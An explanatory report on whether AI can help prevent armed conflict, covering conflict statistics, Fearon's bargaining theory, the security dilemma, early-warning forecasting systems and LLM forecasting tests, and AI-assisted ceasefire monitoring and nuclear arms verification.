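# Whether military and security AI can reduce armed conflict, and how dual-use risks limit it

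## What preventing armed conflict means, and how AI might do it

Proposals to prevent armed conflict with artificial intelligence (AI) cover very different activities. Some researchers build early-warning systems, which estimate where and when violence is likely to begin or worsen. Others work on verification, using satellite images and sensors to check whether a party keeps an agreement. Some developers offer language models to mediators. Armed forces hope that AI will strengthen their defences enough to discourage an attack. Software companies hope to use it to repair flaws, and health agencies to detect dangerous pathogens, before anyone is harmed. Much of this technology is dual-use, meaning that it has protective or civilian uses but can also help someone attack. Whether any of it prevents wars depends on what counts as a war and why wars happen.

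### Counting conflicts and counting deaths

The standard count of armed conflicts comes from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a research programme at Uppsala University in Sweden. UCDP defines a state-based armed conflict as one in which two sides, at least one of them a government, use arms to fight over stated and incompatible positions about who governs a country or holds a territory. The fighting must cause at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year, and UCDP calls the conflict a war if it causes at least 1,000. A conflict is interstate only if the original parties on both sides were governments, so a civil war does not become interstate when foreign troops join it.

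Battle-related deaths include civilians who die in crossfire or bombardment. The deliberate killing of civilians is a separate category called one-sided violence, and fighting between groups that are not governments is another, called non-state conflict.

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) recorded 65 state-based conflicts in 2025, the most since its data begin in 1946. Thirteen were wars, the most since 1992. Eight of the 65 conflicts were between states, up from two in 2023. *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (Bartlett, 2026) lists Russia and Ukraine, India and Pakistan, and Thailand and Cambodia among the eight. In the other 57, a government fought an armed group within its own country.

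*Conflict Trends* (Rustad 2026), an annual overview by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) based on UCDP's data, gives about 245,000 deaths for 2025. That total combines about 153,000 battle deaths in state-based conflicts, 14,500 deaths in non-state conflicts, and 76,500 deaths from one-sided violence, most of them in Sudan, although PRIO's press release puts them all under "battle-related violence". The paper's online abstract gives a total of "more than 255,000" without explaining the extra 10,000. Its non-state and one-sided figures are the same, so the larger total does not include another kind of violence. The lower total is safer, because the three components sum to 244,000 and UCDP itself reports about 244,600. The figure for armed conflict in the strict sense is about 153,000.

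Even good counts of deaths can be revised after publication. *Organized violence 1989–2024* (Davies, Pettersson and colleagues, 2025) reported UCDP's figure of almost 160,000 for all deaths in organised violence in 2024. PRIO now gives 188,000 for the same year. That revision is larger than most effects one could hope to find from new software.

Prevention can aim to reduce incidence, meaning how many conflicts start or continue, or severity, meaning how many people die in them. The two can move in opposite directions. In 2025, the number of state-based conflicts rose to a record while state-based battle deaths, on Rustad's figures, fell below their 2024 level. The war between Russia and Ukraine was one of 65 conflicts, but Uppsala University attributes at least 94,700 deaths to it, about 62 per cent of all battle-related deaths. Ending it would therefore reduce severity far more than incidence.

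More precise weapons can make a conflict less severe without preventing it. If a guided munition spares people near its target, fewer people die, but the dispute remains and so does each side's reason to fight over it. The 25-death threshold can hide this distinction, because a small conflict that drops from 30 deaths a year to 20 disappears from the count even though the dispute is unresolved.

### Why costly wars happen

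War destroys lives and wealth that both sides could have kept by agreeing to the same outcome without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, tries to explain why governments that foresee these heavy losses still fight instead of agreeing to something close to the likely result.

Suppose that A and B dispute a prize worth 100, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes it all. A wins with probability 0.6, and the war costs each side 10. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. Both sides therefore prefer any peaceful settlement that gives A between 50 and 70, and this set of settlements is called the bargaining range. In Fearon's notation, with the prize set at 1, the range runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>, where p is A's chance of winning and c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are each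 side's costs of war. Its width is the sum of those costs, here 20 points, so lowering the costs of war narrows the range.

Now suppose A believes its chance of winning is 0.75, while B believes A's chance is only 0.5. A wants at least 65 and B will concede at most 60, so no deal is possible. In general, bargaining fails when the two estimates differ by more than the combined costs of war. Here they differ by 25 points and the costs come to 20.

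Fearon considers this only half an explanation. Two rational governments with the same information ought to reach the same estimate, so a lasting gap means that each has private information, and both would gain by sharing it. But each also wants a good bargain, so a weak state has reason to bluff, and a strong one may have reason to hide what it can do. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904. Russian leaders thought their victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it told them this, and Japan would have ruined its war plan by explaining it.

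War can also follow when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose A's chance of winning is still 0.6, but A is unsure how much a war would hurt B. The damage to B would be 10 with a probability of four in five, and only 2 with a probability of one in five. B will concede up to 70 in the first case and only 62 in the second. If A demands 62, it gets 62 for certain. If it demands 70, it gets 70 four times out of five and a war worth 50 to it otherwise, which averages 66. A therefore does better by demanding 70, even with a one-in-five risk of war. B cannot dissuade A by saying it would fight, because it would say the same if it were bluffing. Mobilising troops is more convincing because it is expensive and dangerous.

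Fearon's other main mechanism, the commitment problem, can cause war even when neither side has secrets. It arises when a deal would suit both sides today, but one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it later. The clearest case is surprise attack. Suppose the prize is worth 100, each side would lose 10 by fighting, and A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does. A will then keep the peace only for a share of at least 65, while B, which could also strike first, will concede at most 55. Both sides know these numbers and would rather divide the prize than fight, but at least one of them would gain by breaking any division they agreed on. Shifting power has a similar effect, because a rising state cannot credibly promise to keep today's deal once it is stronger.

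He also allows that states may fight over something they cannot divide, such as the Spanish throne in the dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War, but he finds this explanation less persuasive. States can usually add money to a deal, link one issue to another, or even draw lots, and domestic politics tends to be what rules such solutions out.

Fearon's theory is limited in two ways. He deliberately leaves out leaders who misjudge through bias or emotion, and leaders who enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. He considers the second group very important in practice, and better bargaining will not restrain a ruler who gains from war. He also wrote about states, whereas most current conflicts are civil wars. Much of his logic still applies, because war between a government and rebels is just as wasteful and often involves the same mistrust, but rebels who hand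 in their weapons have little means of holding the government to its promises.

### Four routes to fewer wars

In the worked example, AI could help by narrowing the gap between the estimates, even without closing it. If A's estimate falls from 0.75 to 0.68, A would settle for 58 and B would still concede 60, so both would accept a settlement in that range. Forecasting can narrow the gap, as can mediation tools that help each side learn what the other would accept, and ceasefire monitoring when it establishes who fired first. *How artificial intelligence can support peace* (Hegre, 2026) argues on similar grounds that AI can help by giving decision-makers better monitoring, conflict forecasts and scenario analysis.

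How much AI forecasting can help prevent a war depends on why the two sides' estimates of its outcome differ. Fearon distinguishes secrecy from complexity, which can lead analysts with the same facts to different conclusions because a war is hard to foresee. A good model plausibly helps with complexity, but it is much less clear how it would get a government to reveal its war plans, or why a rival should trust its output. A forecast that one government keeps to itself only adds to that government's private information.

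Accurate information can hurt the side that receives it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) proves that in some games between an attacker and a defender, a well-informed AI adviser leaves the defender worse off, on average, than having no adviser. In one of these games, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the adviser learns which and can announce it publicly. The adviser cannot credibly promise to stay silent, because once it knows the answer it has a reason to disclose it. A weak defender then loses the protection of the attacker's doubt. These constructed examples do not show how often the problem occurs, but they do show that more information does not always favour peace.

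Verification can make promises not to attack more credible. In the surprise-attack case, suppose that sensors and image analysis reveal preparations early enough for the other side to get ready. A's chance of winning is now 0.65 instead of 0.75 if it strikes first, and 0.55 instead of 0.45 if it is struck first. A will accept no less than 55 and B will concede up to 65, so they can reach a deal that neither gains by breaking. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, went further and considered AI that brokers peace treaties, or technical means for states to share control of powerful systems, but conceded that this might be a long shot.

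AI can also create the commitment problem that it is supposed to solve. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a case in which the United States seems about to gain overwhelming power from advanced AI, and rivals are tempted to attack before it does. A public promise not to threaten their survival would be easy to break once the United States had that power. Patell and Guest therefore look for steps that would make such a threat difficult or impossible to carry out. They still consider credible restraint difficult in the hardest case, where everyone is certain that the United States alone will gain this power. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two mechanisms to the same race and concludes that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant. Patell and Guest note that others consider such a war far less likely.

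Other measures try to make attacks fail. This is deterrence by denial, which discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed rather than by threatening punishment afterwards. If A holds 40 of the 100 and has a 0.6 chance of victory, war is worth 50 to A, so A will demand more or fight. If B's defences cut that chance to 0.45, war is worth 35 and A does better to keep what it has. AI-enabled forces are meant to work this way. Software repair and pathogen detection apply the same principle to hackers and the makers of biological weapons, some of whom are not bargaining with anybody. Their successes may never affect the Uppsala figures, however, because a cyber attack that kills no one does not count as armed conflict even if it succeeds.

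Fearon's model does not cover accidents, such as when a false alarm or misread radar track sets off an unplanned response. Decision aids that check such signals could prevent some accidents, as could agreements between states on what not to automate. But *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) argued that automation is likely to speed up and complicate military decisions even where humans stay in the loop, and that this could make mistakes more likely. An aid that saves an officer ten minutes reduces the risk only if the officer uses that time to think. If the adversary has the same aid, both sides may feel they have to respond sooner.

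### Telling defence from offence

A state that gets better at defeating attacks does not always make the world safer. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) observes that householders can bar their windows without alarming anyone except burglars, whereas states can rarely protect themselves without alarming other states. Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but any navy strong enough for that could also raid another country's coast, cut off its trade and isolate its colonies, whatever the British intended. This is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, and the other arms in response.

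According to Jervis, the dilemma's severity depends partly on whether defensive weapons and policies differ recognisably from offensive ones. If they do, a state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours. It also depends on the offence-defence balance, which he defines by whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces for attack. When defence costs less, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one, the rival's next step is smaller still, and the arms race dies down. Jervis also asks whether, with existing forces, it is better to strike first or to wait. In 1914 the powers believed that striking first would win the war. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defender an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis argues that if governments had known this beforehand, they would have rushed to their own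 trenches instead of attacking.

It is hard to recognise whether an AI system is meant for defence or attack. A program that counts tanks behind a ceasefire line can also give an artillery battery its targets. One that finds vulnerabilities, flaws that weaken a program's security, helps both the engineers who patch them and the intruders who exploit them. A fortress stays where it was built and faces one way, so rivals can see that it is defensive. To judge software, they would have to know who runs it and with what instructions, and governments tend to keep that secret. Neighbours who cannot tell whether a system is defensive have to plan for an attack, so buying it for protection can provoke the reaction it was supposed to prevent.

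Fearon shows that the effect of an offensive advantage on the risk of war depends on what "advantage" means. The surprise-attack example supports the common view that it makes war more likely. But if a technology only makes total victory and total defeat both more likely, cautious states may value war less, and the bargaining range may grow. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) reaches another unconventional result with a model in which two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states are best off when defence has a strong advantage, because peace then requires few arms, but as offence gains, their welfare falls and later rises again. Knowing that AI "favours the attacker" is therefore little help in predicting the risk of war unless we also know how it changes the odds of winning, the costs of fighting and the gain from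 moving first.

### Evidence about wars that did not happen

Conflict databases don't record prevented wars. If an early-warning system predicts violence, a government sends mediators and no violence follows, the record looks the same as it would after a false alarm. Showing that the warning worked would require knowing what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe.

The rise in conflicts while armed forces have been buying more AI does not show that military AI causes wars or fails to prevent them. Patell and Guest mention American military awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of 200 million dollars. However, nobody knows how many conflicts there would have been without AI; the count for 2025 might have been 60 or 70. States also tend to buy such systems because they already feel threatened, so AI purchases and conflict would probably coincide even if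 AI had no effect. UCDP's researchers are cautious even about far more prominent possible causes. When Bartlett asked whether wars had become worse under the Trump administration, the UCDP analyst Therése Pettersson replied that the data do not allow a direct causal link to specific changes in American policy, and that the increase in interstate conflict began earlier.

The small number of wars also makes it hard to tell whether a tool prevents them. If ten tense borders each had a 5 per cent chance of war in a given year, all ten would stay peaceful in about 60 per cent of years. A tool that halved the risk at each border would raise that to about 78 per cent. A single year, with or without a war, would therefore be weak evidence of whether the tool works. Researchers would need data from many borders or many years, and some reason to think that the places with the tool resembled the places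 without it.

The steps between using AI and preventing a conflict are easier to observe. Researchers can check whether a forecast was right and whether officials acted on it. They can also check whether inspectors caught a violation planted as a test, or whether a patch reached vulnerable machines before an intruder did.

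## Forecasting violence early enough to act

An early-warning system can help prevent a war only if it alerts officials to a danger they would otherwise have missed, while there is still time to act. Several research groups now publish weekly or monthly forecasts of political violence. These forecasts are fairly good at predicting where existing wars will continue, but much worse at predicting where a new one will begin.

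### How an early-warning system works

PRIO and Uppsala University run the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS) and publish its forecasts and code, so outsiders can follow each step. The forecasts are based on UCDP's count of battle deaths, which comes mostly from news reports. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes about a hundred other variables, going back to 1990, that the VIEWS team supplies alongside this count. They include earlier violence in the area, population, climate, natural resources and the state of the economy.

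The researchers then choose a unit of prediction, either a country-month, such as Mali in March, or a much smaller square of half a degree of latitude by half a degree of longitude (about 55 km a side near the equator) in a single month. Hegre and colleagues report that 87 per cent of country-months and 99 per cent of the small squares have no conflict deaths, so a program that always predicted peace would be right just as often but would never warn anyone of violence.

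Next, the researchers train statistical models on past data. A model that forecasts six months ahead learns from pairs of months six months apart, matching what was known in the earlier month to the deaths in the later one. VIEWS combines several models into an ensemble. Each model represents a theme from research on the causes of conflict, according to *ViEWS*, the article that introduced the system. The team adds new data and reruns the models every month. PRIO's *VIEWS* page describes the output as the expected number of deaths for each of the next 36 months and the probability that deaths will pass certain thresholds.

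Three years is a long way ahead to forecast violence. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which compares a rival model with VIEWS, uses six-month forecasts because twelve months is probably too far ahead to predict changing violence reliably.

In December 2025, PRIO (2025) forecast 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine in 2026, 7,700 in Israel and Palestine, and 4,300 in Sudan. The forecast for Sudan had more than doubled in a month. The forecast for Ukraine was less than half of the 59,600 deaths already recorded there in 2025, and PRIO warns that its forecasts tend to be conservative. It also says that VIEWS correctly identified six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven in 2024. But this is a fairly easy test, because large wars often last for years and repeating the previous year's list would probably identify many of the countries too.

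Many of the variables in such models, such as mountainous terrain, poverty and weak institutions, hardly change from month to month. They may show that a country is at risk, but not when fighting will start. ConflictForecast, another public system, uses news text to help with this. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* describes how its developers extract topics from millions of articles and use them as one of the main predictors in monthly risk forecasts. Topics can shift before anyone is killed, but only where journalists are paying attention. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, counted 0.29 English-language articles for each recorded conflict event in Myanmar and 63.9 for each one in Israel.

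The Conflict Alert System (CAST), run by the monitoring organisation ACLED, predicts the number of violent events instead of the number of deaths. A skirmish that kills nobody and a bombing that kills a hundred people each count as one event. CAST and VIEWS can therefore produce different forecasts for the same province and both be right. ACLED's *CAST methodology* describes forecasts for every country and its provinces that cover the next six four-week periods. They are updated weekly and come with accuracy figures for past forecasts.

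### A contest that the recent past was winning

Officials most need to know the risk of a war, which a single expected number of deaths can hide. One death a month for certain and a 1 per cent chance of 100 deaths have the same average, but only the second suggests that risk. VIEWS therefore invited researchers to a contest to forecast a probability for every possible death toll. Thirteen teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025, using data that ended in April 2024. They also submitted forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, as if made at the time.

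The main measure of accuracy was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that deaths will be x or fewer, y is the number of people who actually died, and the term in square brackets equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecaster gives a district an 80 per cent chance of no deaths and a 20 per cent chance of 100. The score is 100 × 0.2² = 4 if the month is peaceful and 100 × 0.8² = 64 if 100 people die. A forecaster who predicts peace with certainty scores 0 in the peaceful month and 100 in the violent one. If the 20 per cent estimate is right, the first forecaster averages 16 over many such months and the second averages 20, so the first does better in the long run despite scoring worse in about four months out of five.

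VIEWS also entered simple benchmarks for the teams to beat. One, Conflictology, takes the death counts from the same place over the previous twelve months of data and treats each count as equally likely to recur. In February 2025, more than halfway through the forecast period, PRIO reported that Conflictology was leading the rankings for both countries and the smaller squares.

The later results are somewhat better for the more complex models. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) cites a VIEWS evaluation that ranked its models first among all contributions for the smaller squares. The ranking does not show whether they outperformed Conflictology, which was included as a benchmark rather than a contribution.

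Their models consist of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of questions about the data. One set of trees estimates the chance that anyone will be killed in a square that month, and another estimates how many will die if so. If the chance of any deaths is 3 per cent, 30 of the forecast's 1,000 sample outcomes come from the second set and the other 970 are zero. When Mittermaier and colleagues tested this on 2018 to 2023, it beat every simple benchmark on CRPS every year. Its margin over the best benchmark was about 10 per cent in 2018, but only about 0.3 per cent in 2022. In 2023, a forecast of no deaths anywhere in Africa or the Middle East scored only about 4 per cent worse than the model.

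Mittermaier and colleagues argue that these margins understate the improvement, because more than 99 per cent of the squares have no deaths in an average month, and these zeros dominate the average. In their simulated forecasts, small differences in score reflected sizeable differences in quality. They also show that their models clearly beat the benchmarks when the comparison includes only countries and years with violence. The simulation is the better argument, because nobody knows in advance which countries will be violent, and leaving out the peaceful ones also leaves out many of the false alarms.

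### Why new wars are harder to predict

The Conflictology benchmark is of little use for preventing new wars, however well it scores, because it gives no chance of violence to any place that has been peaceful for a year. Two of the contest's entries had a similar weakness because they relied only on each country's past deaths. Their developers acknowledged that such models cannot foresee a change of trend or an outbreak. A forecaster can rank well by knowing which wars are already under way, because most deaths occur in them.

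In VIEWS's previous contest, where teams predicted changes in the number of deaths, Hegre and colleagues found that most entries did worse on common measures than a forecast of no change, and that even very sophisticated models tended to miss conflicts in previously peaceful places. Mittermaier and colleagues' model put the chance of any deaths in one grid square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, below 1 per cent, but many people were then killed there.

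Outbreaks of violence in peaceful countries are hard to predict partly because past violence is by far the most informative predictor, and these countries have none. Outbreaks are also rare, so models have few examples to learn from. Countries with similar levels of poverty and political exclusion often turn out quite differently, and data that might distinguish them, such as a rebel commander's intentions, seldom exist. Better data could reduce some of this uncertainty, but probably not all of it. Fearon argues that wars often begin because leaders conceal their strength and plans, which suggests that the most important facts will often be missing from public data.

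The models are better at predicting where people will die than when, which matters more for mediators than for aid agencies. An agency deciding where to store food benefits from knowing that a war will spread to the next province, even without a date. A mediator trying to stop a war from starting needs both the place and the approximate date.

### When a false alarm is worth the money

Even a system that detects most new wars will produce many false alarms, because new wars are rare. In a hypothetical year, three of 150 peaceful countries slide into conflict. A system detects 80 per cent of these onsets and gives false warnings for 10 per cent of the countries that stay peaceful. On average, it issues 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 correct warnings and 0.1 × 147 = 14.7 false ones, so about 14 per cent of its roughly 17 warnings are right.

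A warning system that is wrong six times out of seven can still be worth acting on, depending on what a response costs and how often it works. Suppose that sending mediators and aid costs 50 million dollars per warning, that a war would cause 10 billion dollars of damage, and that the response prevents one in ten of the wars that would otherwise have started. Responding to every warning then costs about 855 million dollars a year and avoids an expected 2.4 billion dollars of damage. Without the warnings, the same programme would have to cover all 150 countries, which would cost 7.5 billion dollars a year and avoid only 3 billion dollars of damage.

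The calculation is sensitive to how often the response works. In this example, the programme must prevent about 3.6 per cent of the wars it is aimed at to break even. The calculation also assumes that a false alarm wastes only money. That is reasonable for a mediator's air fare or extra food stocks, but much less so for sanctions or a troop deployment, which could do serious harm in a country that was never going to have a war.

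Simulations by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) suggest that prevention could save between 26 and 103 dollars for every dollar spent. The simulations assume, rather than measure, how much prevention policies reduce the risk of conflict, which is the hardest part to observe. The estimates are large enough to leave a lot of room for error. If savings rise in proportion to effectiveness, a policy with an estimated return of 26 dollars would break even at one twenty-sixth of its assumed effectiveness. But if a policy has no effect in a particular country, it saves no money there, however expensive the war is.

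### Asking language models instead

Large language models (LLMs) could in principle use information that death counts leave out, such as speeches, rumours and the history of a dispute. Nemkova tested two, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 660 cases from 22 countries. In each case the model had to predict whether deaths over the next 30 days would rise more than 30 per cent above their recent level, which happened in 132 cases. She compared the models using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of warnings that were right with the share of escalations predicted.

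Logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical models, scored 0.402. Llama scored 0.374, and GPT-4o scored 0.333, the same as a rule that always predicts escalation. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the countries with the least news coverage. In the countries with the most coverage, GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases and missed all five escalations that occurred.

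Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into violent and peaceful ones instead of forecasting. But the comparison was unfair, because the regression had eleven figures on recent violence, while the language models had only the country's name and the dates. Any forecaster given so little information could do little more than answer from the country's reputation. A follow-up test is more informative, because the models' scores fell when Nemkova gave them three months of event counts, to 0.252 for Llama and 0.168 for GPT-4o. The regression still had more detailed data, but the extra evidence should not have made the models worse.

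How researchers use a model also affects the result. In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) gave the same two models much fuller evidence on 310 cases in five countries. Llama scored 0.278 when it answered straight away and 0.379 when it first identified why it was unsure, for example because sources conflicted, and then followed an instruction written for that problem. Assigning the reason at random still gave 0.338, so much of the gain may come from making the model try something different. Only 65 of the cases were escalations, and Nemkova and Indukuri call their evidence suggestive.

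OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and Meta released Llama-3.3-70B in December of that year. Both are far behind the best models of 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. Testing newer models on old wars is also a problem, because their training data may include the outcomes.

In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested AI models on the war that broke out in the Middle East in late February 2026, after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized the outcome. They chose 11 moments in the first days of the war, gave the models only the news available at each one, and asked 42 questions whose answers could later be checked. The models often reasoned well about incentives and material limits, and some expected escalation before the fighting began. They were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics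 among many parties, which makes them less useful for conflict prevention because decisions to go to war are largely political. Li and colleagues do not present the study as a forecasting benchmark. It also covers only a crisis that became a war, and a test of early warning would need to include crises that did not.

### From warning to response

Forecasts can prevent violence only if somebody acts on them, and the developers of VIEWS mostly cannot tell whether anybody does. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to one of the project's funders, says that the British, German and Canadian governments use the forecasts for internal planning and other purposes, but that the team is "rarely made privy to how the forecasts are used" because the subject is politically sensitive. The report gives the project the highest possible mark for strengthening its partners' ability to act early, citing its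 free access and its position as the leading public system. It also says that the team cannot know what decisions organisations make with VIEWS. People downloaded VIEWS data more than 5,500 times from a United Nations (UN) data platform in 2025, which suggests interest but doesn't show whether the data changed any decisions.

The false-alarm example suggests one reason officials might hesitate. If they paid for mediation in all 17 countries, about 15 of those efforts would be unnecessary, and any that worked would look unnecessary too. Officials would also need the same money and diplomats for wars already under way.

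One way around this is to agree on the response before the warning arrives. PRIO is working with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization on a fund that would use a conflict index to help trigger payments for early action. Officials would not have to argue over each forecast, but they would have to accept in advance that false alarms would trigger some payments. The fund had not launched when PRIO reported on its work in 2025. It is meant to prevent and soften food crises in places affected by conflict, which may save many lives without stopping any fighting. Hegre and colleagues consider this kind of use more realistic than preventing escalation.

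Some people will act on a warning for reasons other than keeping the peace. VIEWS forecasts how many people will die in a district, but the government decides whether to send a mediator or the army. A government that fears a rebellion could use the forecast to decide where to arrest opponents, ban meetings or station troops. If the crackdown kept battle deaths low, it might look like successful prevention. Publishing the forecasts lets aid agencies and opposition groups see the same danger, but does not stop the government from using them for repression.

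Between states, a warning can create a reason to attack. In the earlier surprise-attack example, A can expect 65 from striking first and only 35 if B does. Suppose A now holds 75 of the 100, so it prefers peace. If a forecast persuades A that B will attack with probability q, waiting is worth 75 × (1 − q) + 35 × q, or 75 − 40q. Once q exceeds one in four, A does better to strike first. Even a false alarm can have this effect, and if B knows what A has been told, it has a reason to attack even sooner.

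## Monitoring ceasefires and verifying arms agreements

Verification can help a government wrongly suspected of preparing an attack show that it is keeping the peace, as long as the other side believes the result. Satellites, drones and microphones produce far more data than people could examine, so AI is mainly useful for picking out the few images or sounds that might show a violation.

### From a rule to a report

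The parties first have to agree on what counts as a violation. In *Enabling Peace*, a study of ceasefire monitoring in Ukraine for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Kemp (2026) considers it untenable to report every burst of small-arms fire. An agreement might instead keep artillery a certain distance from the front and ban drones below 3,000 metres. These rules determine which sensors the monitors need, such as radar to track drones and microphones to locate gunfire. Software then compares the data with what is normal for that place and flags the exceptions. Human monitors check each alert against another source or visit the site, and send their findings to both sides.

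The human check matters because violations may be a tiny share of what the sensors record. Suppose they pick up 1,000 events a day, of which ten are violations and the rest are harmless, such as thunder, tractors and quarry blasts. Software that flags 90 per cent of the violations and 1 per cent of the harmless events will produce about nine correct alerts and ten false ones. If the monitors reject nine in ten of the false alerts, they will still make about one false accusation a day.

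These rates are hypothetical, and real ones are hard to find. Kemp lists a higher probability of detecting violations among the benefits of sensors, but gives no figure. Rates measured on a test range would also be a poor guide to rates on a front line where both armies are trying to fool the equipment. A monitoring mission could estimate its own rates by staging mock violations without telling its analysts.

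### What one false accusation can do

A single false accusation can end a ceasefire that both sides want to keep. Suppose sides A and B each get 10 if both keep the ceasefire and 4 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that side gets 6 and the other gets 0. A then does better by keeping the ceasefire if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to keep it.

Side A starts out 90 per cent confident that side B is keeping the ceasefire. The monitors then report a violation by B. They would report one 90 per cent of the time if B had cheated, and 5 per cent of the time if it had not. A's confidence should fall to about 33 per cent, so A goes back to war, possibly against a side that did nothing wrong. A more accurate monitor raises fewer false alarms, but each one lowers A's confidence further. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, A's confidence would fall to about 9 per cent.

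An investigation can restore some of A's confidence. Suppose investigators confirm 90 per cent of real violations and mistakenly confirm 10 per cent of false alarms. If they investigate the original report, from the monitor with the 5 per cent false-alarm rate, and do not confirm it, A's confidence recovers to about 82 per cent and the ceasefire survives.

The investigators need time, however, and some proposals for Ukraine give them little. CSIS's *What Would a Ceasefire in Ukraine Look Like?* recommends automatic sanctions that take effect immediately if Russia breaks a ceasefire. This makes the threat more credible, but a false alarm could trigger them before anyone has checked it. The Deep Dive's *Ukraine Aligns US, Europe on Ceasefire Breach Triggers* describes a slower plan, in which a coordinated response involving the American military would begin 72 hours after the first breach if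 the violation grew into a broader attack. Three days may be enough to rule out a mistake, but an attacker can take a lot of ground in that time.

### Watching a ceasefire in Ukraine

Kemp expects a ceasefire line more than 1,000 km long with a buffer zone 15 km wide, so monitors would have to watch about 15,000 square kilometres, some of it heavily mined. He recommends several layers of sensors. Satellites and long-range drones would cover the areas well behind the front, while cameras on masts or tethered balloons would watch crossings and important infrastructure. AI could help combine their data in a coordination centre that both sides can use.

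Acoustic and seismic sensors would pick up vibrations in the air and ground, using technology that already helps monitor compliance with the nuclear test-ban treaty. They work at night and could provide basic coverage of the whole conflict zone. Analysts can locate an explosion by comparing when its sound reaches different sensors. Sound travels about a kilometre in three seconds, so a microphone that records a blast three seconds before another is about a kilometre closer to the explosion. This shows where a shell landed. To work out who fired it, analysts also need to find the gun, and Kemp suggests that adding short-range microphones to the network could help.

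In January 2026, the United States and its European partners agreed to set up an American-led body to oversee a future ceasefire in Ukraine, according to Daily Sabah's *US, European allies to set up joint Ukraine mechanism after cease-fire* (2026). Sources cited by Charter 97 (2026), a Belarusian news site, said the American military would lead the monitoring with drones, satellites and unmanned sensors. In May, the European Union announced plans to strengthen its Satellite Centre for the same purpose, according to UATV's *The Easter ceasefire exposed the weakness of temporary silence regimes*. These are still plans, so they provide no evidence yet of how well such a system works.

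The closest precedent is the mission that the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) ran in Ukraine from 2014 to 2022. Soldiers shot at its cameras and drones and interfered with the drones' flights. Kemp cites research suggesting that armies see interfering with equipment as a less risky way to resist monitoring than obstructing human monitors, and also do it to test how the monitors will react. Some sensors may therefore provoke violations. Kemp wants the agreement to treat any attack on monitoring equipment as a violation, but both armies have become much better at disabling such equipment since the OSCE left.

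Fooling a sensor can be more useful than destroying it. Either side, or a rogue group that wants the war to continue, could fly a cheap drone into the buffer zone and blame the enemy. Kemp describes a proposal for every authorised drone to transmit a changing digital signature, so that a drone without one would set off an alarm, though the alarm would not identify who sent the drone. He also recommends digital watermarks to protect images from tampering. A watermark can show that a picture of a burning truck is unaltered, but it cannot rule out that the truck's owners set the fire.

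### Counting nuclear weapons without inspectors

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). The pandemic halted inspections in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

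In *Inspections without Inspectors* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025), Morić and Korda propose an interim agreement that would keep the treaty's limits but replace inspectors with satellites. Each state would share data on its weapons and help the other count them from space. The inspecting side would choose a missile silo and a time, and the host would open the silo door as a satellite passed. To show how many warheads a missile carries, the host would uncover its front section so that a satellite could photograph the re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads as they fall through the atmosphere.

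AI would be used mainly at air bases, where an algorithm would find, classify and count bombers in radar satellite images, which can be taken at night and through cloud. When the weather cleared, a satellite with a high-resolution camera would photograph the code painted on each bomber so that inspectors could check whether the aircraft was where it should be.

Verifying arms limits without on-site inspections has a precedent in SALT II, a treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979. The US Senate never ratified it, but both states observed its limits until 1986 and relied on satellites and other intelligence to check compliance. In January 2025, nearly two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the US government concluded with high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. Analysts outside government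 found hundreds of new missile silos in China within two months in 2021. A detection rate cannot be calculated from these successes because nobody knows what the analysts missed.

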